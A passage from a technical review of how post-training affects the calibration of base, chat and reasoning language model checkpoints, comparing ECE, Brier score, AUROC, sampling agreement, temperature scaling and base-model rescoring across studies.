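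In theory, SFT should be better for calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that its log loss moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the training data. The Zephyr comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues fits this, since SFT damaged calibration much less than DPO did. OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 don't fit as well, because SFT seems to have made both overconfident.

The theory is consistent with those cases only if its conditions were not met. Training for several epochs on a small instruction dataset can lower the training loss while the loss on new questions rises, as happened with the older image classifiers. This seems to be what happened when Zhu and colleagues trained on Alpaca and saw the damage to calibration grow with each epoch. Factual test questions may also differ from the instruction data, in which case a low loss on the instructions guarantees little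 about calibration on the test.

The preprint's abstract attributes the damage to "RL instruction-tuning", while the ICLR abstract attributes it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The later wording fits the evidence better, because most of the chat checkpoints in the study went through both SFT and some form of preference or reward training.

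## Scientific questions, the Mistral exception and reasoning models

Besides base and chat checkpoints, several open families now include reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Müller and colleagues tested all three types on scientific and mathematical questions. They measured confidence first from option letters, then by repeatedly sampling long answers.

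| Family | Base | Chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | July 2024 release | July 2024 release | None |
| Mistral Small 24B | Version 3.1 | Version 3.2 | Magistral Small |
| Llama 70B | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama |
| Llama 4 Scout | Yes | Yes | None |
| Qwen3 30B | Yes | Yes | Qwen3 Thinking |
| Gemma 3 27B | Left out of the letter test | Yes | None |
| No base checkpoint in the study | None | Ministral 8B | gpt-oss 20B and 120B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B |

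The Llama 70B and Mistral Small pairs are less closely matched than the others, because the chat checkpoint is a later version than the base. DeepSeek made its two models by training existing Llama and Qwen models on text from its much larger R1 model. OpenAI has released no base checkpoint for its gpt-oss models.

### One prompt for every model

The option-letter test has 25,316 questions from four datasets: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (the harder part of a school science set), a four-option version of GSM8K, and GPQA (graduate-level science questions whose answers are hard to look up). Base and chat checkpoints chose a letter immediately, while reasoning models chose one after reasoning.

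The four prompts that Müller and colleagues tried drew very different shares of the probability onto the four letters.

| Prompt | Base | Chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and Markdown headings | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Plain questions and answers | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Long description of the answer format | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Letter between special tags | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

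The plan was to give each model the prompt that worked best for it, but all the published results use the first prompt, which has the best average over the three kinds of model. That prompt suits chat and reasoning models, whereas base checkpoints put more than twice as much probability on the letters with a plain prompt.

Rescaling the probabilities of the four letters to sum to one removes the shortfall, and it clearly improved the calibration of the Mistral Small base. Müller and colleagues concluded that the raw probabilities mostly reflect how well a model has grasped the task, which is close to what He and colleagues called format uncertainty. But a base checkpoint that handles the prompt poorly may also spread its probability more evenly over the letters, and rescaling doesn't undo that. The prompt may therefore explain some of the contrast with the chat checkpoints, but not all of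 it, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same contrast with a plain prompt.

The Gemma base has no result on this test because no answer letter appeared among its 20 most likely tokens on any question, with any prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read letter probabilities from the Gemma 3 27B base and measured 73% accuracy on MMLU, so a technical fault seems more likely than the model being unable to do the task.

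The error bars on the calibration curves and some of the ECE values show the middle 95% of results from 1,000 random resamples of the data. GPQA has only 448 questions, so at 50% accuracy, chance alone could move a score by nearly 5 points either way. The error bars reflect uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of prompt, which looks like the bigger risk here.

### How a polarized model gets a low ECE

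A polarized model puts nearly all its probability on one letter for nearly every question. Müller and colleagues chose not to judge such models by ECE alone, and a hypothetical pair of models answering 1,000 easy questions shows why.

| Checkpoint | Answers | Confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, first group | 800 | 0.93 | 792 |
| Base, second group | 200 | 0.70 | 158 |
| Chat | 1,000 | 0.99 | 950 |

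Both checkpoints answer 950 of the 1,000 questions correctly. The base checkpoint is underconfident in both groups, and its ECE is 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.09, or 0.066. The chat checkpoint looks better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.04. However, 42 of the base checkpoint's 50 errors are in the second group, and a confidence cut-off at 0.8 would flag them. The chat checkpoint gives every answer 0.99, so no cut-off can separate its errors from its correct answers. On a harder set where it is right 55% of the time, its ECE would rise to 0.44 even if it still gave every answer 0.99.

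The paper shows two plots of real data side by side. Accuracy rises with confidence in the first and is unrelated to it in the second, yet the second has a lower ECE and only a slightly lower AUROC. The paper therefore also prints the entropy of the bin counts under its full set of plots. This entropy is 0 when every answer lands in the same bin.

### What post-training did to the letters

Post-training raised ECE in most families, and most chat checkpoints were polarized on all four datasets. ECE was much higher on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU. Müller and colleagues think this is because letter probabilities capture uncertainty about a fact but not uncertainty that builds up over several dependent steps. A simpler explanation for polarized models is that their ECE roughly equals their error rate, which rises as the questions get harder.

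They also argue that adjusting the temperature can't repair polarization, because the gaps between the model's raw scores have become so large that the differences among them are mostly noise. They didn't test this, and other results count against it. In *SupportCal*, fitting a single temperature removed nearly all the calibration error of the Gemma 3 4B chat checkpoint, which is about as polarized as any. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut et al., 2025) found that the top option's probability still helps predict whether a chat model is right, at least for models that do well on the task. Letting a model abstain when that probability was low improved its results.

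The two findings are compatible if the information survives in differences too small to see on a plot. In a choice between two options, score gaps of 5 and 10 give probabilities of 0.993 and 0.99995, which fall into the same bin. Dividing both gaps by 5 gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88. Polarized scores are therefore useless at face value but may still contain information.

### The Mistral exception

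Mistral's models were the notable exception to polarization, though an earlier version of the paper more cautiously reported a few exceptions among them. Both versions seem at odds with the results of Huang and colleagues on short factual questions, where post-training raised the ECE of Mistral 7B by 0.28 and of Mistral Nemo by 0.25.

The model version explains part of the conflict. Müller and colleagues didn't test Mistral 7B, whose chat versions had badly calibrated letter probabilities both in *SupportCal* and in the tests by Moore and colleagues. But Mistral Nemo is in both studies, so the version can't explain the conflict over that model.

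The prompt is also an unlikely explanation. The chat prompts included three solved examples in one study and none in the other, but in He and colleagues' tests, solved examples left the ECE of chat models about the same or raised it. The task matters more. On the factual questions, Mistral Nemo's accuracy fell by 10 points after post-training, which alone could account for about 0.10 of its gap if its confidence had stayed the same. How confidence is measured probably matters too, since an averaged token probability depends on wording and the probability of an answer letter hardly does.

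The two papers also measured different things. Polarization describes the shape of the confidence scores, and a model can be badly overconfident without it. If a chat model's scores range from 0.5 to 0.95 and its accuracy is 25 points below its confidence at every level, its ECE is 0.25, about the size of Mistral Nemo's gap, even though its plot shows no collapse. The exception is therefore best read as a finding about letter probabilities, which stay more spread out in Mistral's newer chat checkpoints than in those of other families. It does not show that these checkpoints' free-text answers are well calibrated. Neither team scored Mistral Nemo both ways on the same questions, which would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

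### Reasoning models divide by developer

Magistral Small works as a reasoning model only with a particular system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). With that prompt, its letter probabilities collapsed onto one option, as did those of gpt-oss. According to Müller and colleagues, the reasoning of both models settles on one option early and never seriously examines the others. The reasoning of the DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3 Thinking goes through several options and includes doubts about them. Their letter probabilities stayed spread out, and their calibration was about as good as that of the base models or better, but their reasoning was much longer.

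*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) stopped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B at each token of its reasoning and had it answer immediately. In the example the paper prints, the model's answer was right at every point, but its confidence kept rising and falling.

Calibration varies more clearly by developer than by model size or architecture, so Müller and colleagues suspect the training recipe, either what the reward favoured or how the developer supervised the reasoning. They call this a hypothesis and their findings observational, because the developers haven't published their training configurations and nobody varied one part of the recipe while holding the rest fixed.

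There are other reasons for caution about the reasoning models. The test has six, and they aren't independent, since the two DeepSeek models learned from the same teacher and the two gpt-oss models are siblings. No base checkpoint exists for gpt-oss, so its collapse can be described but not measured as a loss from a base model. Magistral often reasoned in circles until it ran out of tokens, so the team had to cut its reasoning at 4,096 tokens, add a sentence telling it to choose a letter, and read the next token. That reduced the unusable answers from 8,604 to 123, but the letter probabilities then follow reasoning that the researchers cut short.

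Qwen3 30B is the cleanest case because its base, chat and reasoning versions all come from one developer. DeepSeek built its Llama model from Meta's Llama 3.3 chat checkpoint, so that model's spread-out probabilities suggest that further training can undo polarization.

In other studies, how chat and reasoning models compare depends heavily on the questions. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found reasoning models both more accurate and better calibrated than chat models on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, and reinforcement learning improved calibration further, even outside the subject used for training. On factual questions, small models that had learned reasoning only through SFT were often worse calibrated than chat models. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), which used short questions, the two kinds of model differed little. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found reasoning models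 well calibrated on MMLU and ARC-Challenge but poorly calibrated on GPQA and SimpleQA. The paper points out that MMLU and ARC-Challenge are older, but they are also easier for current models, so age may explain little of the difference.

### Agreement between long answers

A letter that a model gives after its reasoning reflects only the one chain that it happened to write. The model's overall probability of answering B is an average over all the chains $r$ it might have written:

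$$P(\text{B}) = \sum_{r} P(r)\,P(\text{B} \mid r)$$

Suppose six reasoning chains in ten end in B and four in C, and the model assigns 0.99 probability to the final letter each time. Its letter confidence is then 0.99, but its overall probability of answering B is about 0.60. Sampling several chains makes it possible to estimate this overall probability.

Müller and colleagues tested 12 chat and reasoning models. They took 250 questions from each dataset, added more science and arithmetic sets, and drew ten replies per prompt, for a total of 685,000 replies. Average reply length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged each of the four options as correct or incorrect in a separate prompt. The confidence of each reply was the share of the ten replies that reached the same conclusion. For example, if seven of the ten accept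 an option, those seven get a confidence of 0.7 and the other three get 0.3.

Agreement rose and fell with accuracy on both kinds of question, for both chat and reasoning models, and the team judged it well calibrated. The other three methods failed. Stated confidence took only a few values, mostly high, and did not indicate correctness in chat models, although gpt-oss did somewhat better on GPQA and on university-level science calculations. P(True) was polarized in most models. The last method multiplies the confidence scores of all the tokens, so long replies score close to zero, with a thousand tokens at 0.99 each giving about 0.00004.

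The paper's summary statistic slightly overstates how well calibrated the winner is. It measures the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, so a model that is overconfident by 0.3 at every level would still score a perfect 1. The plots and ECE values are better evidence of calibration. Sampling also did less well in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, where chat models were miscalibrated when they reasoned through maths problems. That study scored only the most common answer to each question, whereas this one scored every reply. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten and gives four different wrong answers in the rest, scoring only the top answer gives an error of 0.40, while scoring all ten replies gives 0.28. This difference in scoring accounts for some of the disagreement between the studies, but probably not all of it.

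Müller and colleagues left base checkpoints out of this test because they found that these models didn't understand the task well enough to write long answers. The good result for chat models therefore can't show whether calibration differs between base and chat checkpoints. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (2024) provides some limited evidence by comparing Llama 3.1 70B before and after instruction tuning. After tuning, token probabilities were a worse guide to which answers to accept, while a measure of uncertainty designed for the task stayed about as useful or improved.

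For reasoning models, a base checkpoint may not be a good reference. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimated confidence for five Qwen3 models using their base checkpoints, with and without the reasoning in context. These estimates did worse than agreement between samples on every dataset, possibly because a long chain of reasoning differs so much from what the base checkpoint would generate.

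*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement between sampled answers with stated confidence on three reasoning models and 17 tasks. With a moderate number of samples, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement did. Combining the two worked better still, even with only two samples.

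## What part of the gap comes from confidence and what part from accuracy

A chat checkpoint can have a higher ECE than its base checkpoint because it is more confident or because it is less accurate. Paired checkpoints rarely have the same accuracy. Post-training raised accuracy in all six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested on MMLU, but accuracy fell in all five pairs that Huang and colleagues tested on factual questions. An ECE gap of the same size therefore reflects different changes in confidence in the two studies.

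### ECE as confidence minus accuracy

If a model is overconfident in every bin, confidence exceeds accuracy in each one and the absolute value in the ECE formula has no effect. The sum then simplifies to

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \bar c - a,$$

where $\bar c$ is the mean confidence over all answers and $a$ is the accuracy. Mean confidence can't exceed 1, so the ECE of such a model can't exceed $1 - a$. A model that gets 80% of its answers right has an ECE of at most 0.20, while one that gets 50% right can reach 0.50.

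If some bins are underconfident, ECE is larger than mean confidence minus accuracy. Mean confidence always lies within one ECE of accuracy, above or below it. The published tables don't show whether the base checkpoints are overconfident or underconfident, so ECE and accuracy give a range for their mean confidence.

For Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, accuracy fell from 55.3% in the base checkpoint to 45.6% in the chat checkpoint, and ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262. If the chat checkpoint is overconfident in every bin, as the paper's reliability diagrams suggest, its mean confidence is 0.456 + 0.262, or about 0.72. The base checkpoint's mean confidence must be close to its accuracy of 0.55, because its ECE is so small. So about 0.10 of the chat checkpoint's ECE comes from lost accuracy and about 0.16 from added confidence.

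The same arithmetic works for the other four pairs. The last column is a range because the base checkpoint's mean confidence could be anywhere within one ECE of its accuracy.

| Pair | Accuracy lost | Mean confidence of the chat checkpoint | Rise in mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.107 | 0.79 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.101 | 0.74 | 0.15 to 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.097 | 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.18 |
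| Qwen3 8B | 0.080 | 0.78 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.076 | 0.81 | 0.23 to 0.36 |

Lost accuracy makes up more than a third of the final ECE for Llama and Mistral Nemo but only a fifth for the two Qwen models, whose confidence rose more. The accuracy figures are less reliable than the confidence figures because the chat checkpoints had no solved examples in their prompts and because the paper's appendix shows accuracy rising after post-training. If the appendix is right, the whole gap comes from added confidence.

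Gemma 3 4B on MMLU is the opposite case. Accuracy rose from 49.5% in the base checkpoint to 58.1% in the chat checkpoint, and ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.421, a gap of 0.36. Adding the chat checkpoint's accuracy and ECE gives a mean confidence of 1.003, which is above the maximum of 1. The sum assumes overconfidence in every bin, and one or two right answers with low confidence would be enough to break that assumption and cause the excess. The true figure must be very close to 1. The base checkpoint's mean confidence was between 0.43 and 0.56, so confidence rose by at least 0.44. The ECE gap is smaller because the gain in accuracy offset 0.09 of that rise.

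In the other five MMLU pairs too, confidence rose by more than the gap. For Llama 3.1 70B, ECE rose by 0.05 while mean confidence rose by at least 0.10, so up to half of the added confidence was warranted.

Gemma 3 4B's ECE is also at the ceiling of $1 - a$, so further training could not raise it without lowering accuracy. Müller and colleagues warn about this collapse, in which ECE mostly reflects accuracy.

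The Brier score doesn't split cleanly into a confidence part and an accuracy part, because the effect of each depends on the other. If every answer has the same confidence $q$ and accuracy is $a$, the score is $q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$. If accuracy falls from 0.55 to 0.45 while confidence rises from 0.55 to 0.72, the score rises by 0.073. Accuracy accounts for 0.010 of this rise if it is changed first, and 0.044 if confidence is changed first.

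### Accuracy-controlled evaluation

The split above treats confidence as unrelated to whether an answer is right. Most models are at least a little more confident when they are right, so a fall in accuracy also lowers their mean confidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, account for this. They consider two models that have the same distribution of confidence on their right answers, with mean $\mu_1$, and the same distribution on their wrong answers, with mean $\mu_0$. The models differ only in accuracy. If every bin is overconfident for both,

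$$\mathrm{ECE}_A - \mathrm{ECE}_B = (a_B - a_A)(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0).$$

If two models both have a mean confidence of $\mu_1 = 0.9$ on right answers and $\mu_0 = 0.7$ on wrong ones, the one that is right half the time has an ECE of 0.30 and the one that is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.14. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for the Brier score, which is a linear function of accuracy under the same assumption. For Llama 3.1 8B, a separation of 0.2 between mean confidence on right and wrong answers would reduce the part of the ECE attributed to accuracy from 0.097 to 0.078 and increase the part attributed to confidence.

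Their framework, ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation), compares two models in three ways:

- Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Across their comparisons, this kept a median of 78% of the questions and never less than 55%.
- Distribution alignment keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. Each right answer gets a weight of $a_B/a_A$ and each wrong one $(1-a_B)/(1-a_A)$, where $A$ is the more accurate model.
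- Candidate alignment pools the answers of both models and has each model judge every answer in the pool.

One study compared small with large models from Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss, and thinking with non-thinking modes of Qwen3 and gpt-oss. It measured confidence in three ways: stated confidence, P(True) and agreement between ten samples. Across 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, the more accurate one model was relative to the other, the lower its relative ECE tended to be (a correlation of −0.67).

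A ranking reversal occurs when the model with the better raw score has the worse score after alignment. The reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53% across settings for small versus large models and reached 65% for thinking versus non-thinking. Of 120 comparisons of raw ECE, only 28% kept the same winner under all three alignments. Two of the five datasets have only about 200 questions, so some reversals may be noise, but most survived resampling. In the median case, the raw and aligned results had opposite signs in 92% of resamples.

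ACE can also make a calibrated base checkpoint look miscalibrated, because it selects or reweights answers by whether they are right. Suppose a base model gives every answer a confidence of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time, while its chat version gives every answer 0.60 and is right half the time. Their ECEs are 0 and 0.10. Reweighting the base model's answers to an accuracy of 50% raises its ECE to 0.20, which is worse than the chat model's, even though the base model was perfectly calibrated. A reversal under ACE is therefore evidence that accuracy affected the comparison, but not proof that the model with the lower ACE is better calibrated.

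Yang and colleagues tested no base checkpoints, but their method can be applied to matched base and chat pairs. The chat checkpoint is more accurate on MMLU, so raw ECE already favours it. Reweighting its answers to match the base's accuracy lowers the accuracy of every bin. If the chat model is overconfident throughout, this can only increase its ECE and widen the gap. For Gemma 3 4B, right answers would get a weight of 0.85 and wrong ones 1.21, and if the model were fully certain of every answer, its ECE would rise from 0.42 to 0.51.

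Reweighting to equal accuracy narrows the gap on the factual questions. Reweighting a calibrated Llama 3.1 8B base to the chat checkpoint's accuracy would give it an ECE of at most 0.10, still far below the chat checkpoint's 0.26. A reversal is also less likely in these pairs because their accuracies differ little. Yang and colleagues saw far fewer reversals when accuracy differed by less than 10 points. All six MMLU pairs and three of the five factual pairs differ by less than that, and the other two differ by barely more.

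Candidate alignment resembles an existing test of base and chat pairs. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked both checkpoints for P(True) on all four MMLU options, so both judged the same answers. The chat checkpoint was worse calibrated in every pair.

### Whether chat confidence still ranks answers

If a chat model is overconfident by a consistent amount, rescaling its scores easily fixes the problem, because they still rank right answers above wrong ones. Rescaling can't help a model that gives right and wrong answers the same score. AUROC distinguishes these cases because it depends only on the order of the scores. Two models with the same distribution of confidence on right answers and the same distribution on wrong answers have the same AUROC even if their accuracy differs, so AUROC avoids the problem that Yang and colleagues describe.

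Plaut et al. measured it for 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU and HellaSwag, with two wordings of the prompt and no solved examples. The confidence was the probability of the answer letter. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the open ones ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits. These are the averages for the families that also have base checkpoints in the studies above:

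| Chat checkpoint | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 0.52 |
| Falcon 40B | 44.2 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4 | 0.82 |

Most of the 14 models were clearly overconfident, yet the ten most accurate ones ranked right answers above wrong ones significantly better than chance in 99 of 100 tests. The other four did so in only 20 of 40 tests. AUROC rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), but calibration error was not significantly correlated with accuracy (−0.21). With 14 models, the −0.21 is too imprecise to contradict the correlation of −0.67 that Yang and colleagues reported.

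Plaut et al. also let the models abstain when confidence fell below a threshold chosen on 20 labelled questions. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −2. Per 100 questions, Llama 3 8B went from −24 points to 10 and Llama 3 70B from 35 to 47. Mistral 7B improved from −29 to −1.5, still below the 0 it would have scored by never answering.

The paper concludes that fine-tuning distorts uncertainty information instead of erasing it. The test included no base checkpoints, so it shows that some of this information survives but not how much the base models had. An AUROC of 0.71 could reflect nearly all of the original information or half of it.

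### Temperature scaling

He and colleagues flattened Llama-2-Chat's probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant $T$. The developer usually chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on questions with known answers.

If a single constant $T$ corrects most of the error, the error was mostly one of scale. But $T$ can slightly change the ranking of answers across questions, because it acts on all the options at once. Suppose one question has a single rival 2 points behind the top option, and another has three rivals, each 3.2 points behind. At $T = 1$ the top options have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.89. At $T = 3$ these become 0.66 and 0.49, so the order reverses.

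*BaseCal* compares temperature scaling with rescoring. In rescoring, the base checkpoint takes the question and the chat checkpoint's answer as input, and the average probability it assigns to the answer's tokens becomes the confidence. Each cell gives ECE, then the Brier score.

| Chat checkpoint | Questions | As released | Temperature scaling | Rescored by the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.173, 0.209 | 0.023, 0.170 | 0.031, 0.172 |
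| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.341, 0.312 | 0.090, 0.185 | 0.112, 0.179 |
| OLMo 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.212, 0.247 | 0.029, 0.194 | 0.027, 0.195 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 0.107, 0.215 | 0.031, 0.202 | 0.038, 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 0.257, 0.261 | 0.226, 0.235 | 0.039, 0.147 |
| OLMo 2 7B | MMLU | 0.247, 0.276 | 0.171, 0.228 | 0.047, 0.172 |

All the scores in a row are for the same answers, so accuracy is the same too. If two sets of scores are both well calibrated, any difference in their Brier scores must then come from how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the rescaled chat scores and the base's scores have almost the same Brier score in all three families. The chat checkpoint's own probabilities therefore seem to be about as informative about its answers as the base's, but they are on the wrong scale.

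The result is different on MMLU. For Llama 3.1 8B, both corrections bring ECE below 0.04, but the Brier score is 0.202 after temperature scaling and 0.147 after rescoring, so the base's scores separate right answers from wrong ones much better. Some of the difference in Brier score may come from how the temperature was fitted. Another method in the same comparison also uses a single temperature, but chooses it without labels, to match the base's probabilities on questions where the two checkpoints agree. Its Brier score was lower than the labelled fit's for all three families. It still did worse than the base's own scores, at 0.180 against 0.147 for Llama.

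A single temperature also works well only on questions of similar difficulty. *BaseCal* fitted one for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions and applied it to another, and ECE was on average 0.089 higher than with a temperature fitted on the second set. Accuracy differs greatly between these sets, and a temperature that lowers mean confidence to 70% leaves it far too high on questions the model gets right 30% of the time.

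### What the base checkpoint can correct

Rescoring needs no labels, but it requires a second model in memory and another pass through it. It also can't show that the chat checkpoint kept the information, since the confidence comes from the base. The team's linear map from the chat checkpoint's internal state to the base's is better evidence that it did. Its ECE averaged 0.186 across all the tests, against 0.164 for full rescoring. The map worked about as well on question sets it had not seen in training as on those it had.

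*BaseCal* also reports that accepting only answers above a cut-off gave higher accuracy with the mapped scores than with the chat scores, at every cut-off from 0.5 to 0.95. This is weaker evidence of better ranking than it looks, because the mapped scores are lower on average. Fewer answers therefore pass any given cut-off, and a stricter filter raises accuracy even if the ranking is no better. A fair test would accept the same number of answers with both sets of scores.

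*Calibration without Ground Truth* shows when a calibrated base model can improve a chat model's probabilities without labels. The condition is that no set of true outcomes could make both models calibrated. Suppose a chat model gives 0.95 to half its answers and 0.75 to the other half, while the base gives all of them 0.65. If the base is calibrated, 65% of the answers are correct, so the chat model's average of 0.85 is too high. The smallest correction subtracts 0.20 from each score, giving 0.75 and 0.55, which lowers the Brier score by 0.04 regardless of which answers are correct. On three 8B pairs and three multiple-choice datasets, the method reduced the chat models' ECE by more than 40% on common benchmarks.

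The guarantee depends on the base model being calibrated, and *BaseCal* reports a case where it isn't. On Natural Questions, the base's scores for chat answers had an ECE of 0.23 to 0.32, so the correction would push the chat model towards a poorly calibrated reference.

A change of scale also doesn't fully explain the gap where the two checkpoints choose different answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues found that chat models are systematically more confident where the two checkpoints agree, which a temperature can largely correct. Where they disagree, their internal processing diverges sharply at a particular middle layer. Flattening the chat model's probabilities changes neither its answer nor the processing that produced it.

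### Confident errors and repeated samples

The strongest sign of lost information comes from semantic entropy, a score based on disagreement between sampled answers. Huang and colleagues report that it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51, almost chance, in chat models.

Those figures come from their test of answers that chat models gave with at least 0.95 confidence. Selecting only confident answers pushes AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose a chat model gives 100 answers with full agreement, 80 of them right, and 100 with partial agreement, 40 of them right. Agreement has an AUROC of 0.71 over all 200 answers, but 0.50 among the 100 with full agreement, because they all have the same score. The result shows that chat models make errors that sampling can't detect, but it doesn't show that their samples are uninformative over all questions.

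*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found that ten samples from an aligned model all had the same meaning on 40% of 790 TruthfulQA questions. Any score based on disagreement between samples is constant on those questions, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The entropy of the token probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.60 there, and 0.72 on GSM8K. For Qwen3 14B, the share of questions on which all ten samples agreed rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the chat version. Average token entropy fell by only about a third, from 1.18 in a base model to 1.06 after SFT and 0.78 after DPO.

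This agrees with Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that averaged token probability ranked confident answers better than agreement did. But the surviving signal is of limited practical use for catching confident errors. Huang and colleagues tried five methods on Llama 3 8B's chat checkpoint, including a threshold on entropy and a vote among ten samples, and none removed more than 8.3% of these errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers.

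Confident right and wrong answers followed nearly the same course through Mistral 7B when its provisional next token was read at each layer. The margin between the top two tokens stayed near zero until the last 15% of the layers, then jumped. Probes of the middle layers found no trace of the correct name. This doesn't conflict with the linear map in *BaseCal*, because a model's internal state can contain a sign that an answer is doubtful without containing the right answer.
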